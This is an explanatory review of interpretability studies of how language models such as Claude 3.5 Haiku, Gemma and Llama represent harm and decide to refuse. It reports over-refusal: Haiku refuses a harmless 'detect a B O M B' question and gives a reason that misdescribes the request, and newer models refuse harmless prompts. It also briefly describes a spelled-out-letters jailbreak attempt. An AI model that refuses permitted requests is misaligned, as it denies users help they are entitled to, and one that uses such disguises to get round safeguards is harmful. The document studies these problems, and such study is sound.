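The danger features activate a group of harmful-request features. These activate features for situations in which the assistant should refuse, which activate features that make "I" more likely at the start of a refusal. Lindsey and colleagues treat these as three groups but say the boundaries between them are fuzzy in practice.

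The graph also contains features for the assistant warning a user. The features for the assistant's role and for refusal normally inhibit these warning features. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that training pushed Claude so strongly towards its standard apology that the model suppresses a warning that would otherwise be appropriate.

### Three ablations

The graph describes the copy of Haiku that uses transcoder features, and Haiku itself may work differently. Lindsey and colleagues therefore suppressed groups of features in Haiku and recorded its most likely answer each time. They set the features to minus two or minus three times their original values, rather than to zero.

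Suppressing the danger features weakened the warning features and the whole chain leading to refusal. Haiku then wrote the advertisement, though it eventually added a warning. The researchers had not suppressed anything at the words "bleach" and "ammonia" in Haiku's own reply, and they think these words reactivated the danger features. This suggests that the pair of words can readily activate them even in a cheerful advertisement.

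Suppressing the harmful-request features stopped Haiku from refusing immediately, but its answer was closer to a public safety announcement than a normal advertisement. The model still had the information that the mixture was dangerous, but this alone did not produce the usual refusal.

The third ablation suppressed the features for a conversation between a human and an assistant. These features help cause the standard refusal and also inhibit warnings, so the graph predicts that suppressing them will make Haiku warn the user instead, which Haiku immediately did. One answer from these experiments opened with a warning in capital letters not to mix bleach and ammonia, then mentioned respiratory damage, chemical burns and death.

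The changes in Haiku's answers are better evidence than the changes in its features. Lindsey and colleagues hold the model's activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so the direct effects of an ablation on other features up to that layer are certain to match the graph. They point this out and regard the model's output as the most important check. The outputs fit the graph well, but they come from a single prompt, and flipping features to large negative values could have effects that removing them would not.

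### A dangerous mixture or a pair of words

Haiku's behaviour alone doesn't show that it detects the combination of the two products, because a model that simply adds up cues could behave in the same way. Suppose the words "bleach" and "ammonia" each add 0.6 towards refusal, and the model refuses whenever the total passes 1. It would write an advertisement for either product alone but refuse one for both, because their total is 1.2.

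The graph is evidence against this explanation. If the simple sum were right, bleach and ammonia would each contribute to refusal separately, and features about mixing them would be unnecessary. Haiku has such features, and it stopped refusing when the researchers suppressed them.

A result from Ameisen and colleagues' work on arithmetic suggests why a model would need them. Suppose that product A is dangerous with B, and C is dangerous with D, but A with D and C with B are harmless. Now imagine a single danger feature that gets its input directly from the four products, in amounts *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and becomes active above a threshold *T*. For it to detect both dangerous pairs, *a* + *b* and *c* + *d* must each be above *T*. But

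$$(a+d) + (c+b) = (a+b) + (c+d) > 2T,$$

so at least one of the harmless pairs must also be above *T*. The feature cannot detect both dangerous mixtures without raising a false alarm about a harmless one.

Haiku solves the same problem with an intermediate step when it adds two numbers. Ameisen and colleagues found features that work like entries in a lookup table. For example, one responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, and feeds into features for sums ending in 5. The features for bleach and ammonia could work the same way, each responding to a particular mixture and feeding into more general features for harmful requests.

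Haiku may have memorised that bleach and ammonia are dangerous together. Household advice often warns against mixing them, and the model has probably seen many such warnings in pretraining. Lindsey and colleagues describe the refusal as requiring a simple inference, but a memorised association between the two products and danger would produce much the same graph and the same results in all three ablations. A better test of reasoning would use two products that are dangerous together because of their ingredients but are rarely mentioned together.

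The feature labels cannot settle this. In the arithmetic study, the researchers first took a feature for adding 6 and 9 to be a feature for any sum ending in 5, because of the text that followed it in their examples. They could check the label by running all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Nobody can run every request involving dangerous products, and Ameisen and colleagues expect labelling errors to be much worse for the many subtly different refusal features.

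The study compares the pair only with each product alone, so it doesn't show whether Haiku refuses because the user wants to promote the mixture or because the request mentions the mixture at all. A request for a poster telling people never to mix bleach and ammonia would contain the same product names and probably activate the same danger features, but a model that weighs requests in context should write the poster. None of the groups that Lindsey and colleagues name in the graph represents advertising. This is only weak evidence that mentioning the mixture is enough to cause a refusal, because the simplified diagram could have left out an advertising feature that mattered.

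The case is therefore good evidence that the model does not refuse by checking for single forbidden words. It is also some evidence that the model does not add up separate cues, but the model could still be using a list of forbidden pairs of words.

### What the graph leaves out

"Bleach" and "ammonia" are at different positions, so attention has to move information about them to the same position before any feature can respond to the combination. The graph shows the information that arrives and its effects, but it cannot show why the model moved that information there, because attention is frozen.

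Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku in what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. In the graph, the answer "B" traced back to features on that option. The graph didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that computation determined where the model attended, which the graph doesn't explain. The graph for bleach and ammonia could have a similar gap. If attention already favours pairs of chemicals that react with each other, part of the recognition happens there and is missing from the graph.

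Freezing attention also makes it harder to tell whether the model weighs cues in context or just adds them up. Each target's input is a sum with fixed weights only because the researchers hold attention constant. On another prompt, the attention patterns would differ, and the same feature could have a larger or smaller effect. A single graph can therefore look additive even if the model gives each concept a weight that depends on the rest of the request. Detecting this would require comparing graphs for several related prompts.

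Error nodes, which stand for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce, are another gap, because researchers can neither interpret them nor trace what caused them. Lindsey and colleagues say that even the graphs they chose to present contain significant contributions from error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues, for example, gave Haiku a request for malware with part of the text scrambled, and it refused. Refusal features were active at the start of the reply, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not find out what had activated those features.

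A graph also normally includes only active features, so it is poorly suited to explaining why a model does not refuse. When Haiku advertises bleach alone, the danger features may stay inactive because their input is too weak or because something else suppresses them, and the graph would not normally show which. Comparing two similar prompts can reveal relevant inactive features, which is how Anthropic found Claude's known-entity features. Lindsey and colleagues report no features that favour complying with the bleach-and-ammonia request, but the most important ones might be inactive during a refusal and therefore missing from the graph.

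The transcoder may compute the MLPs' output differently from the MLPs, even where it predicts that output accurately. Ameisen and colleagues checked this by comparing the influence of one feature on another in their graphs with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model, and found a correlation of 0.72. When they made the same change in the copy and in the original, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged considerably over further layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for short steps than for the whole path from a word to a refusal, though ablations directly support the main steps for bleach and ammonia.

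Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts of all kinds that they tried. They present successful cases as existence proofs, which show that a mechanism operates in at least one example but not that it operates in others. This selection limits what the bleach-and-ammonia case can show about how Claude refuses in general. The request is short and plainly worded, and the transcoder happens to have features for the well-known danger it involves. The researchers had not scaled the method beyond prompts of about a hundred tokens, and it handles long chains of internal reasoning poorly. Contextual weighing would matter most for requests whose purpose becomes clear only over a long conversation, which are also the hardest to trace.

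### Newer Claude models

Nobody seems to have published a comparably detailed trace of a refusal in a newer Claude model, although Anthropic has continued to use attribution graphs. In the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's safety tests, Anthropic reported experimenting with these graphs as part of its alignment assessment. In the April system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic analyses the model's internal activations during reinforcement learning and when the model takes overly aggressive actions, but it covers the model's refusals to help with AI safety research in a separate section.

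Anthropic's interpretability researchers have also published short notes in *Circuits Updates* on more general tools. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) use a feature's connections to later parts of the model to predict whether steering with it will change the model's behaviour. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) describe sparse autoencoders that average over a turn of conversation. Either tool might help in studying refusal, but the team asks readers to treat such notes like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting.

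Researchers outside Anthropic cannot repeat the bleach-and-ammonia experiment on Claude because they have no access to its weights, but they can make the same kind of attribution graph for other models. Anthropic released a library that generates these graphs for popular open-weight models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025), and Neuronpedia hosts an interface for exploring them.

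## A question about detecting a bomb in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues also studied Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusal of a more familiar request, "How do I make a bomb?" Haiku replied that it does not provide instructions for making weapons or explosives, and suggested that a user with violent thoughts talk to a counsellor. As with the advertisement, the researchers traced back from the "I" at the start of the reply.

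In the graph, the word "bomb" activates features for bombs and weapons. These combine with the word "make" to activate features for making a bomb, which activate features for dangerous weapon requests. The weapon-request features and features for a user's request to an assistant together activate the harmful-request features, which make a refusal beginning with "I" more likely.

The researchers tested this account on a disguised request that Haiku had failed to recognize. They added a "make a bomb" feature at ten times the strength it reached later in Haiku's own answer. The harmful-request features became active, and Haiku could now refuse immediately. The researchers then tried features that respond to "bomb" in more general contexts. Refusal did not become the most likely reply at any strength, and its probability never rose above 6%. This is evidence against the idea that Haiku refuses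 whenever the concept of a bomb is present. However, the "make a bomb" feature caused a refusal only when the researchers let the attention patterns change, so part of the mechanism lies outside the graph.

Haiku answers the ordinary question "How do I detect a bomb?" It mentions that trained experts have techniques for this, then advises the user to leave suspicious objects alone, evacuate the area and call the emergency services. The reply explains little about detection, but it is sensible for someone who may be in danger.

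The two questions differ only in the verb. As with bleach and ammonia, a model that just adds up words could get both right. But it would wrongly refuse "How do I make a bomb shelter?", which is harmless but contains both "make" and "bomb". That question would be a harder test of whether Haiku responds to how the words fit together.

### Spelling out the word

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. In *Life of an unsuccessful jailbreak*, an informal note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Chen and Lindsey (2025) studied one that failed. They asked Haiku to put the separate letters "B O M B" together and explain how to make what they spelled. They also told it to answer immediately, without thinking step by step. They had planned to use this prompt only as a baseline and expected the spelling to bring Haiku slightly closer to complying.

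Haiku refused, and at first its graph looked familiar. The model combined the letters into the word "bomb", which activated features for bombs and weapons. These led to harmful-request features and then to the output "I". But the researchers found no features specifically for making a bomb. The word "make" weakly activated one early harmful-request feature, but otherwise the bomb features led directly to the harmful-request features.

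If the verb hardly mattered, Haiku should still refuse when "make" is replaced with "detect", even though the request is then harmless. Chen and Lindsey made this change, and Haiku did refuse. Its reply began "I do not provide advice about creating explosives or weapons", which differs by one word from the first sentence of its reply to the harmful version. It then recommended contacting the police if the user was concerned about safety.

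Haiku also refused when asked only "How do I detect a B O M B?", without the instructions to assemble the letters and answer immediately, which might have looked suspicious themselves. This time it added that a user with thoughts of violence should speak to a counsellor, a friend or the authorities.

These results are more convincing than those of many steering experiments because the researchers changed only the prompt. The graph also led them to an unexpected finding, since they had thought the spelling would weaken the refusal. They report that further tests confirmed Haiku was more likely to refuse the spelled-out version than an ordinary question. However, they print individual replies rather than refusal rates, so the size of the effect is unknown.

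### A refusal that describes the wrong request

Haiku's reply implies that the user wanted to create explosives. To find out why, Chen and Lindsey made a second graph, tracing back from the word "creating". The word had two main sources: the concept of a bomb from the prompt, and features for naming something harmful that the assistant would refuse to do. They interpret this to mean that, after beginning with "I do not provide", Haiku had to finish the sentence with something it does not provide. Making bombs was a plausible choice, although the user had not asked about it.

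They tested this by suppressing each source in turn, setting its features to minus ten times their original values. Suppressing the features for saying "bomb" reduced the features for saying "making" to 1% of their original activation. Haiku's sentence then continued with "identifying or detecting specific individuals or groups", which Claude does refuse to help with but which is unrelated to bombs. Suppressing the features for the assistant refusing made the features for saying "making" inactive. The sentence then continued with "bomb detection", which accurately describes the question but is not something Claude normally refuses to discuss.

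Both results fit the idea that "creating" depended on the bomb concept and the refusal together. Both new continuations also contain a form of "detect", which suggests that information about the user's verb was available while Haiku was writing its reply, even though the reply described a different request. The exact wording is weak evidence because minus ten is an extreme setting; the researchers went no further than minus three in the bleach-and-ammonia experiments.

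The graphs suggest that Haiku's stated reason was a result of its refusal. Features for making a bomb played no visible part in the choice of "I", and the refusal then helped to produce the word "creating". Someone who read only the reply would probably conclude that Haiku had misread "detect" as "make" and refused for that reason. When Lee, Breck and Arditi steered Gemma, the stated reasons matched the concepts they had added, so those reasons might have reflected the cause.

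A mistaken explanation can also be unpleasant for the user. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 harmful prompts to 16 language models and classified the refusals. Most of the models gave mainly ethical reasons, which put the blame on the user, and the researchers warn that this can make people feel ashamed or provoked in sensitive situations. The requests in that study were harmful, whereas Haiku suggested counselling for violent thoughts to someone who had asked how to recognise a bomb.

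### Keyword matching or suspicion of disguise

The graph correctly predicted that the verb would not matter, but it does not explain why Haiku refused. A bomb feature that activates several harmful-request features may contribute to the refusal, but it cannot be the whole cause, because it is more active on the ordinary question about detecting a bomb, which Haiku answers. That answer also shows that Haiku does not simply refuse whenever it recognises the word "bomb". When Chen and Lindsey traced back from the early harmful-request features, they mostly reached the transcoder's error nodes.

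They speculate that the spelled-out word resembles jailbreaks that Haiku saw in training and learned to refuse. Direct evidence might be a feature for obscured text that is active on various jailbreaks and activates the harmful-request features. They did not find one, but it could be hidden in the error nodes.

The idea is plausible because safety training can make models refuse harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) attributes over-refusal to such prompts, which may involve role play or a hypothetical situation. An eight-billion-parameter model refused them in 17.5% of attempts. The researchers trained the model on its own helpful answers to these prompts so that it would learn to distinguish prompts that only look suspicious from harmful requests. These examples involve the framing of a request rather than the spelling of a word,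 so they support the guess about Haiku only indirectly.

Haiku's suspicion, if that is what it is, could also be broad or narrow. The model might react to any word spelled out this way, only to dangerous ones, or only to the letters "B O M B". The last would be keyword matching, with the spaced letters as the keyword. All three would explain the refusal, but they predict different responses to other harmless questions.

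| Question | Suspicion of any spelled-out word | Suspicion of spelled-out dangerous words | Reaction to "B O M B" only |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do I detect a B O M B? | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| How do I detect a G R E N A D E? | Refuses | Refuses | Answers |
| How do I detect a L E A K? | Refuses | Answers | Answers |

Chen and Lindsey do not report tests with other spelled-out words, but when they hid the word "bomb" in another way, Haiku answered the question about detection normally. This is some evidence that disguise alone does not cause refusal. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) found in *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* that Claude 3.5 Sonnet nearly always decoded disguised harmless text in formats it could read, but decoded harmful instructions exactly in only about 60% of cases. Haiku's refusal therefore seems more likely to be a response to dangerous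 words in disguise than to disguise in general, though Haiku may have learned to respond only to that one string of letters.

Treating the spaced-out spelling as a possible disguise would be a way of using context. The spelling is evidence about what the user wants, because people trying to get round a filter have a reason to put spaces inside the word "bomb" and people who want to keep a building safe rarely do. But the verb is much better evidence, and Haiku gave it almost no weight. On this pair of questions, Haiku's response depends on what the user is asking when the word is spelled normally, but largely stops depending on it when the letters are spaced out.

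Alternatively, Haiku may fail to connect the verb "detect" with a word spread over four positions. Attention would have to make this connection, and Chen and Lindsey's graphs hold attention fixed. But this failure would explain only why "detect" did not help, not why Haiku refused, since adding general bomb features hardly ever made it refuse.

Anthropic has since worked on this gap in the method. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain attention patterns in terms of pairs of features and add this information to attribution graphs. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Harm Pressure in Multiple-Choice Question Settings*, looked for such pairs in Haiku and found that harm-detection features interact with a "refuse and redirect" feature and change what the model attends to. A similar analysis might show what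 happens to the verb in the bomb question, but error terms could again obscure the result. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues found that these also interact with the refusal feature, in ways they have not fully characterised.

Newer models also refuse harmless questions that look harmful. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) covers six models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 5. They refused at most 2.8% of the prompts in XSTest, an older test of over-refusal, but between 15.2% and 45.2% of those in FalseReject, which is newer and harder. Some refusals by newer systems would not show up in an attribution graph of the model, because a separate classifier blocks the prompt. On another difficult set, a classifier blocked 17.4% of the prompts sent to Opus 5, and the model itself refused a further 6.2%.

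### Misleading feature labels

Chen and Lindsey's reading of the graph depends on its features representing bombs in general rather than bomb-making. Readers who look up the published examples could reasonably disagree, because some of the features seem to be specifically about making bombs. The researchers had labelled the features using a different, internal collection of texts, and they say the published examples are misleading because the open dataset they come from is too narrow. If most texts about bombs in a dataset are about making them, a general bomb feature will look like a bomb-making feature.

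To show this, they wrote more varied prompts and measured how active two of the features became. The percentages below are relative to each feature's highest activation in the published examples.

| Feature | Text | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Bomb | A username containing "bombayrocks" | 114.9% |
| | A question about the slang meaning of "bomb" | 113.5% |
| | Python code defining a class called "Bomb" | 90.2% |
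| | "How to make a bomb" | 89.3% |
| Harmful request | A command to open a file whose name promises bomb instructions | 88.5% |
| | "How do I make a bomb?" | 78.8% |
| | A question about the contents of a notorious manual for making explosives | 78.2% |
| | "How to make a bomb" | 68.2% |
| | "How do you make a chemical weapon?" | 67.6% |

The first feature clearly isn't specific to making bombs, since it is more active on part of the name "Bombay" than on a request for instructions. The harmful-request feature is harder to interpret. It responds about equally to a request for a bomb and to a question about the book, which could come from a student or a curious reader. Rewording the bomb request barely changes its meaning but lowers the feature's activation by more than ten percentage points, so the activation is a poor measure of how harmful a request is.

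The researchers also searched for the prompt that would activate the harmful-request feature most strongly. The best they found, at 110.3%, suggested searching online for a violent political group, the manual and instructions for building bombs. The feature may partly represent a subject area, such as political violence, rather than the user's wish to do harm.

The main finding about the verb does not depend on these labels, because Haiku refused the harmless question whatever the features in the graph represent. The labels matter more for explaining that refusal. A feature called "harmful request" may be active because the model has classified the request as harmful, or because the prompt mentions a subject that often comes up in harmful requests.

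Researchers outside Anthropic have found similar problems in an open model. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) studied Llama 3.1 8B using SAE features that another language model had labelled. A feature labelled "references to coffee" was also active on "coffin", apparently because both words contain "coff". When they suppressed it, the model completed a sentence about a funeral with "casket" instead of "coffin".

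They also compared five coffee features from the same layer, using ten terms chosen to fit each label. The matching feature responded most strongly in only two of the five groups. Two other features had exactly the same label as the one that responded to "coffin", but came from different layers and affected the model's output differently. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) makes the related point that a label can describe one feature correctly and fit many others equally well.

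Another Llama feature has a label that refers to exposure to hazards or influential experiences, but it is also active on "exposure" in a passage about photography. If Llama refused a question about camera settings, a researcher who saw this feature active might conclude that the model had detected a danger, when the feature was only responding to the word "exposure".

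## Separate features for harm and for refusal in two open models

The traces of Claude 3.5 Haiku suggest that features for a particular danger activate more general features, which then make the model refuse. But each trace covers a single prompt. In a study published at EMNLP in November 2025, Yeo and colleagues looked for a similar sequence in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, using seven categories of harmful request. They conclude that both models have separate features for harm and for refusal, and that the harm features help activate the refusal features.

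### Choosing the features

Yeo and colleagues started their search from the refusal direction. In every layer, they kept the ten SAE features whose directions had the highest cosine similarity to it. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. In Gemma, which has 26 layers, this left 260 candidates out of more than a million features.

They then estimated how much each candidate contributed to refusal. Activation patching would need a separate run for every feature, so they used a cheaper approximation called attribution patching. It compares the model's normal run on a harmful request with a run in which the researchers have removed the refusal direction, so that the reply tends to begin with some word other than "I". If a feature has strength *a* in the normal run and *a*′ in the altered one, its estimated effect is roughly

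$$(a' - a) \times \frac{\partial m}{\partial a},$$

where *m* is the probability of the other word minus the probability of "I". A feature gets a high score if removing the refusal direction changes it a lot and the choice of first word is sensitive to that change. The researchers averaged the gradient over ten points between the two runs. This should reduce the saturation problem that made Lee, Breck and Arditi doubt whether their refusal gradient would work on refused prompts. The 20 candidates with the highest scores formed the final set.

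In Gemma, neither step worked well alone. Without the restriction to similar features, attribution patching selected features for creativity and programming syntax, because its score depends entirely on the choice between two first words. Similarity alone found features that had little effect on refusal. Reversing the sign of the features found by combining the two steps stopped many refusals of harmful requests, and activating them on harmless instructions produced refusals. However, the researchers chose the features using the same harmful requests they tested them on, so reversing the features may not stop as many refusals on new requests.

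### Features shared by seven categories

Yeo and colleagues used CatQA, a collection of harmful questions in 11 categories, to find out what the features do. They kept the seven categories in which the models refused more than 80% of the questions, including fraud, physical harm and adult content, and listed each model's top 20 features for each category. Seven features appeared in all of Gemma's lists, leaving 13 category-specific features in each. Ten appeared in all of Llama's, leaving ten in each.

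Yeo and colleagues reversed the shared features while holding the category-specific ones at their original values, then reversed the category-specific features while holding the shared ones. The shared features had more effect on refusal in every category. In Llama, the category-specific features had hardly any effect on their own. The researchers therefore interpreted the shared features as refusal features and the others as harm features, which influence refusal indirectly.

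The result in Llama fits two explanations. A fraud feature may cause refusal by activating the shared features, in which case holding them fixed would block its effect. Or the fraud feature may play no part in refusal. Distinguishing these explanations requires an experiment in which the shared features can change in response to the fraud feature.

### Suppressing harm to see whether refusal falls

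In the next experiment, Yeo and colleagues set the category-specific features to minus three times their original values and measured the shared features at the special tokens that end the prompt, where they are most active. The suppression rate is

$$\frac{A - A'}{A},$$

where *A* is the activation of the shared features before the change and *A*′ their activation afterwards. If the activation falls from 50 to 26, for example, the rate is 0.48. For comparison, the researchers did the same with sets of random features 100 times larger. The results are averages over the seven categories.

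| Model | Features suppressed | Suppression of shared features | Fall in probability of "I" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Category-specific | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| | Random | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Llama | Category-specific | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| | Random | 0.19 | 0.04 |

Suppressing the harm features reduced the shared features by about half and made the model less likely to begin with "I". This supports a path from harm to refusal. If harmful requests only activated the two sets of features separately, both would be active on the same requests, but suppressing the harm features would leave the shared features unchanged. In Llama, the result also suggests why the harm features had so little effect when the shared features were held fixed.

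The shared features fell about as much in Gemma as in Llama, but the probability of "I" fell almost twice as much in Gemma. Yeo and colleagues suspect that Gemma's harm features also influence the reply directly, bypassing the shared features, because they found the harm features active at the final tokens as well as on the words of the request.

The random sets are a weaker comparison than their size suggests, because multiplying an inactive feature by minus three changes nothing. If one feature in 500 is active on a token, a random set of 1,300 will contain only two or three active ones. The researchers do not mention choosing random features that were active on the prompt. A stricter comparison would use active features with about the same total strength as the harm features.

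A bigger problem is that the harm features resemble the refusal direction. Their average cosine with it is 0.19, compared with 0.23 for the shared features. Two random directions in a space of this size typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in magnitude. Suppose a harm feature has a strength of 10 at the final token. Changing it to −30 subtracts 40 units along its direction, which removes 40 × 0.19 = 7.6 units along the refusal direction. A shared feature that responds to the refusal direction would then weaken even if the model never used the harm feature.

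Suppressing the harm features only on the words of the request would largely avoid this. Any effect on the shared features at the end of the prompt would then have to pass through attention, as expected if the model first detects a danger and later prepares a refusal. A second useful test would be to suppress the shared features, which should leave the harm features unchanged if influence runs only from harm to refusal. Yeo and colleagues report neither test.

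The result for Llama needs extra caution because an intervention with a multiplier of −3 may disturb much more in the model than its assessment of harm. In an earlier search for a suitable multiplier, the researchers had chosen −3 for Gemma but only −1 for Llama, which they found more sensitive. Even at −1, interventions on Llama's selected features lowered its accuracy on a set of science questions from 81.7% to 77.6%. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* also reports worse performance on several benchmarks after amplifying features that mediate refusal.

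### What the labels leave open

A feature can appear in all seven lists because it represents harmful requests rather than refusal. Features like the harmful-request features in Haiku's graphs would be active for fraud, violence and every other category, so Yeo and colleagues' method would count them as refusal features. Suppressing them would also prevent refusals, so the experiments don't show whether the shared features represent "this request is harmful", "I should decline" or some of each.

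The examples the researchers print do not settle the matter. Their list of refusal features in Llama includes ones labelled for safe use of products, advertising, and violence and the consequences of conflict. The violence feature sounds more like a harm feature than a refusal feature. However, according to an appendix, the lists contain features of both kinds, and automatic labels are unreliable.

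The category-specific group is just as mixed, because it contains every feature missing from at least one category's top 20. A feature ranked in the top 20 for six categories and 21st for the seventh would count as a harm feature. Yeo and colleagues found that features for violence, legal terminology and consequences often appear in several categories. They suggest, but have not tested, that the model may go from harm to legality, then to consequences, and finally to refusal. That sequence would look much more like weighing a request than a direct link from a dangerous word to refusal would.

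The numbers seven and ten would probably change with a list of the top 30 features instead of the top 20, or with another SAE, so they are not counts of the models' refusal mechanisms. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that SAEs for one part of Llama 3 8B shared just 30% of their features when they differed only in the random seed used to start training.

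The search may also have missed some interesting upstream features. For example, an early feature for ammonia could have zero cosine similarity with the refusal direction and still contribute to refusal, because later layers can combine it with a feature for bleach to produce a signal to refuse. The first step of the search would have discarded such a feature. The gradient method in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* doesn't require features to resemble the refusal direction, because it measures their influence through the layers in between.

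Features that favour complying would tend to point away from the refusal direction, so the search would exclude them too. The study is therefore not evidence that Gemma and Llama lack such features. Joad and colleagues' results give another reason to be wary of searching around one direction. They found that steering with any of several geometrically different directions was about equally effective at making models refuse, and features close to one of these directions could be far from another. Yeo and colleagues acknowledge that restricting the search may be a poor choice if their refusal direction is poor, and that a small feature set may omit relevant features.

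### Using the models' mistakes

In Yeo and colleagues' experiments, harm and refusal nearly always occurred together because the models refused most of the CatQA requests. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated the two by studying harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused. They analyzed the activations of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B without an SAE.

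They examined two positions, the last token of the user's request and the last of the special tokens that follow it. At each position, they averaged the activations for harmful requests that the model refused, and separately for harmless ones that it answered. They then checked which average a new activation *h* was closer to:

$$s = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{answered harmless}}).$$

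The score *s* is positive if *h* is closer to the refused harmful requests.

At the end of the request, the model's mistakes mostly grouped by harm. Harmful requests had positive scores even if the model answered them, and harmless ones had negative scores even if it refused. At the end of the prompt, the pattern reversed and the mistakes grouped by whether the model refused, though in Llama 2 this appeared only in later layers. So information about whether a request is harmful seems to be present at the end of the request, and information about whether to refuse a few tokens later.

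Zhao and colleagues also found that the models refused fewer harmful requests when the special tokens were missing, and took this as a sign that refusal depends on these tokens. Yeo and colleagues saw a drop too but attributed it to the unfamiliar prompt format, although they agreed that refusal features are strongest on the special tokens.

Zhao and colleagues extracted a harmfulness direction from activations at the end of the request and a refusal direction from activations at the end of the prompt to test what the activations represent. The two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2. In Llama 3, steering along the harmfulness direction made the model refuse up to 94% of harmless instructions, and steering along the refusal direction made it refuse up to 100%. Since both directions can cause refusal, the steering experiment does not show that they represent different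 things.

The researchers therefore invented a task in which recognising harm and refusing should produce opposite answers. They gave the model a request, such as how to kill the lights in a room, and asked it to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. Steering along the harmfulness direction moved the answer for harmless requests from "No" to "Certainly", as if the model now classified them as harmful. Steering along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction led to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

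This is the strongest evidence in either study that harm and refusal are separate. If the refusal direction represented danger, adding it should have produced "Certainly". Adding it instead seems to make negative or refusing words more likely, whatever the question. This helps clarify what the direction represents, which Arditi and colleagues had left open in 2024. The study also found that harmfulness directions differ between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more alike. Yeo and colleagues' category-specific and shared features fit that pattern, although the two teams used different methods and mostly different models.

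However, the two studies mean slightly different things by harm. Zhao and colleagues point out that the harm features in the SAE study often correspond to dangerous trigger words, whereas their own direction represents harmfulness in general. Yeo and colleagues likewise report that features often match the words that activate them. For example, a "risky behaviour" feature is active on "overdosing". A question about preventing overdoses could therefore activate that feature strongly and still have a low harmfulness score.

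This difference could explain some over-refusal. Zhao and colleagues tested harmless prompts that the models had wrongly refused. The harmfulness score at the end of the request classified 100% of them as harmless in Llama 2, 78.5% in Llama 3 and 91.6% in Qwen2. The researchers take this as support for the idea that superficial features of a prompt can trigger refusal. Perhaps an alarming word activates a harm feature of the kind that Yeo and colleagues found, and this sometimes leads to refusal through something like keyword matching, even though the model represents the whole request as harmless. Neither team measured both kinds of harm signal on the same prompts, so this explanation remains a guess.

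### Probes for harm and probes for refusal

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict something from a model's activations. A dense probe uses all the numbers in an activation, while a sparse one uses a few SAE features. Yeo and colleagues trained both kinds on plainly harmful and plainly harmless requests, giving the sparse probe only the shared features. They then tested the probes on new requests, half of them disguised harmful requests that the model had answered. The sparse probe averaged 0.86 accuracy in Gemma and 0.75 in Llama, compared with 0.68 and 0.51 for the dense probe.

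These figures measure how well a probe tracks the model's behaviour, not how well SAEs detect harmful requests. The researchers counted "harmless" as the correct answer for the disguised requests because the model had not refused them. Reversing the scores for those requests, as in the last column below, shows how well the probe detects harmful requests.

| Model | Probe | Plainly harmful requests | Disguised, if "harmless" is correct | Disguised, if "harmful" is correct |
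|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Shared features | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| | Dense | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Llama | Shared features | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| | Dense | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

The dense probe is the better detector of harm in both models. In Llama, it classified 97% of the disguised requests as harmful, even though the model had answered all of them. Yeo and colleagues call this overfitting to the harmful label. It could also mean that the information about harm was still present when the model failed to refuse, as Zhao and colleagues found at the end of the request. The shared features predicted behaviour much better, which supports treating them as closer to refusal than to harm.

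In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested probes for detecting harmful prompts in the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2. They labelled prompts as harmful whether or not the model refused them, and included unfamiliar kinds of prompt in the tests. Their dense probe had an AUROC of 0.999, which means that it nearly always gave a harmful prompt a higher score than a harmless one. A single SAE feature could not fit the training examples. About 20 features together worked on familiar kinds of prompt but did noticeably worse than the dense probe on unfamiliar ones.

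Some prompts in the test set help show whether a probe detects context or only keywords. The researchers took harmful text and changed the task around it, for instance by asking the model to put the text in capital letters or find synonyms for its key words. These prompts keep all the alarming words but count as harmless because the model does not have to do what the text asks. The dense probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on the whole set, so it can't have failed on many of them. Gemma's activations must therefore contain information about what the user wants done with the words, but a probe cannot show that the model uses this information when it decides whether to refuse.

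Part of the signal for harmful intent is in the SAE's reconstruction error, where a study of features would not find it. When Smith and colleagues trained a dense probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations, performance fell by 0.048 on unfamiliar prompts and by less than 0.001 on the training set. The team suggests several possible reasons for the poor results, including that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or that the SAE may not have learned the right ones. This experiment and negative results from other groups led the team to give SAE research a lower priority.

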